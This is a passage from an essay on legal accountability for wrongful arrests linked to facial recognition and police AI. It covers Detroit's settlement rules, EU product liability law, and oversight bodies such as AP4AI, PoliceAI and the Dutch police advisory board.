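- A match and a line-up together do not justify an arrest. The police need further evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.
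- If prosecutors bring charges, the police must give them the forms that record the search and the quality of the picture.

Several of these rules would have stopped the Williams case. Shoplifting is not on the list of crimes, and the security consultant would not have counted as a witness. The requirement for independent evidence matters most, because the software could not have supplied that evidence. Five people may have to sign before an arrest, which could recreate the problem of many hands. The forms reduce that risk by requiring the police to state what other evidence they found, so the commanders have something specific to approve or reject.

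The disclosure rule also helps people who never sue. The police must record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database. If the software returned one old photograph of a man but not several others of him, the defence has a reason to doubt the match, as the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) explains.

Under the new rules, any violation is major misconduct, and the stated remedy is dismissal. The settlement also places duties on the force itself. It had to audit its cases from February 2017 to August 2023 and tell prosecutors about any arrest or warrant that rested only on a face match, or on a match and a line-up. It must train officers and may not weaken the protections for four years. The force told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that only general policies on technology, identification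 and arrests had guided officers when Williams was arrested. This supports his complaint against the city, although the force mentioned it to show how much had changed.

Detroit police ran 100 face searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Only one of the nine produced a lead. The settlement alone cannot explain the fall, because the number had already dropped from 136 in 2021, and another wrongful arrest in 2023 had led to a new lawsuit. The figures do not show whether the remaining searches are more reliable or how many cases went unsolved, but they suggest that police use the tool less when they must find other evidence and get senior officers to sign off.

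Other cities have combined payment with reform. Bloomington, Minnesota, settled with Kylese Perryman, who spent five days in jail and 30 days on home monitoring after what his lawyers call a faulty face match. According to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*, his lawsuit alleged that the police did not contact eyewitnesses or consider his alibi, and overlooked that he had tattoos and the suspect did not. The city will change how it alerts other agencies about suspects. These alerts are a useful place to intervene because a doubtful identification can look more certain when it comes from another police force.

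Detroit's rules cover only facial recognition, so they would not have protected the driver. A police force could apply the same principle to network links by requiring evidence from outside the chart before anyone asks for a warrant. A call to the driver's employer could have provided that evidence.

### Suing the supplier

Suppliers are harder to hold accountable. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims over discrimination and other violations of rights. In February 2025 the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme, and Bauer notes that no successor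 is planned.

Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after that date. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A mistake by the police would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. These rules could help victims a great deal when only the supplier understands how the software works.

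But the Directive's list of damage leaves out most of the harm a wrongful suspicion causes. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover loss of liberty as such, lost income without an injury, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The driver could not use it to claim for his nine days in custody or the loss of his job. He might have a claim if the arrest caused a diagnosed psychological illness and he could show that the software was defective. The compensation could then include income he lost because of the illness. A shop owner whose bank wrongly froze her account would usually get nothing under the Directive, since her losses are purely financial.

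National law can fill some of the gaps. German civil law, for example, allows claims for negligent harm to a person's liberty, so the driver could sue the supplier without relying on the Directive, although he would lose some of the Directive's help with evidence. The police could also sue under their contract, but a supplier would reply that its manual had mentioned the weakness. A force could avoid that argument with a contract clause requiring the supplier to pay if tests on the force's own cases show more errors than the supplier promised. Such a clause would give the supplier a reason to report errors early but would not give the driver a claim.

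### Who sets the standards?

European and British bodies have tried to settle who is responsible before harm occurs. Europol's Innovation Lab and CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, lead a project called Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI). Its 12 principles for police and justice agencies include legality, transparency, independence, explainability, and enforceability and redress. Another principle, compellability, would let oversight bodies demand access to information, systems and people. In the driver's case, an inspector could use that power to obtain the supplier's tests and the alert quota, which a disciplinary hearing against the analyst might never examine.

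AP4AI's principles are voluntary, so an oversight body has this power only if a law grants it. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) turns accountability into tasks for British forces, with considerations for different roles, from chief officers to users, at each stage from buying a system to retiring it. Setting these out by role makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else tested the software.

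PoliceAI, the British centre that opened in June 2026, can influence practice more directly. It supports and coordinates police forces, and its head was behind the pause on AI-drafted court statements. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, the centre will explain how its chosen tools work and how it evaluates them. It is due to join a planned National Policing Service. If it tests products for all 43 police forces in England and Wales, they will not each have to discover the same defect, but a mistake in its evaluation could affect them all.

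PoliceAI also promotes the technology it evaluates. In December 2025, before PoliceAI opened, the law reform organisation JUSTICE called for an independent body to set national standards (*New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing*, 2025). Liberty's *Predictive policing* argues that voluntary oversight is failing and that the police should not assess their own work. An expert centre like PoliceAI is still useful because it can catch technical faults that a general regulator would miss. But a body that wants more forces to adopt AI should not also make the final decision on whether a product is safe enough.

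The Dutch police have received outside advice on the same problem from their Scientific Advisory Board. The board's report, *Navigating No-Man's Land*, covers seven challenges, and its title refers to officers who work with data and AI without clear rules or protection. The report warns against innovation without oversight, clear limits or suitable legislation, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam, where the working group's chair, Marc Schuilenburg, is a professor. This warning is close to the IOPC's concern about accidental misconduct, but the report also covers the role of legislators and the police's dependence on foreign technology.

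Schuilenburg says that the police endorse the recommendations and are acting on them. An advisory board cannot hold them to that, and the police leadership rejected this board's advice on predicting crime. The AP4AI principles, PoliceAI and the Dutch report could each have helped to prevent the driver's arrest by making someone test the links or give the analysts clear rules, but none of them would entitle him to compensation.
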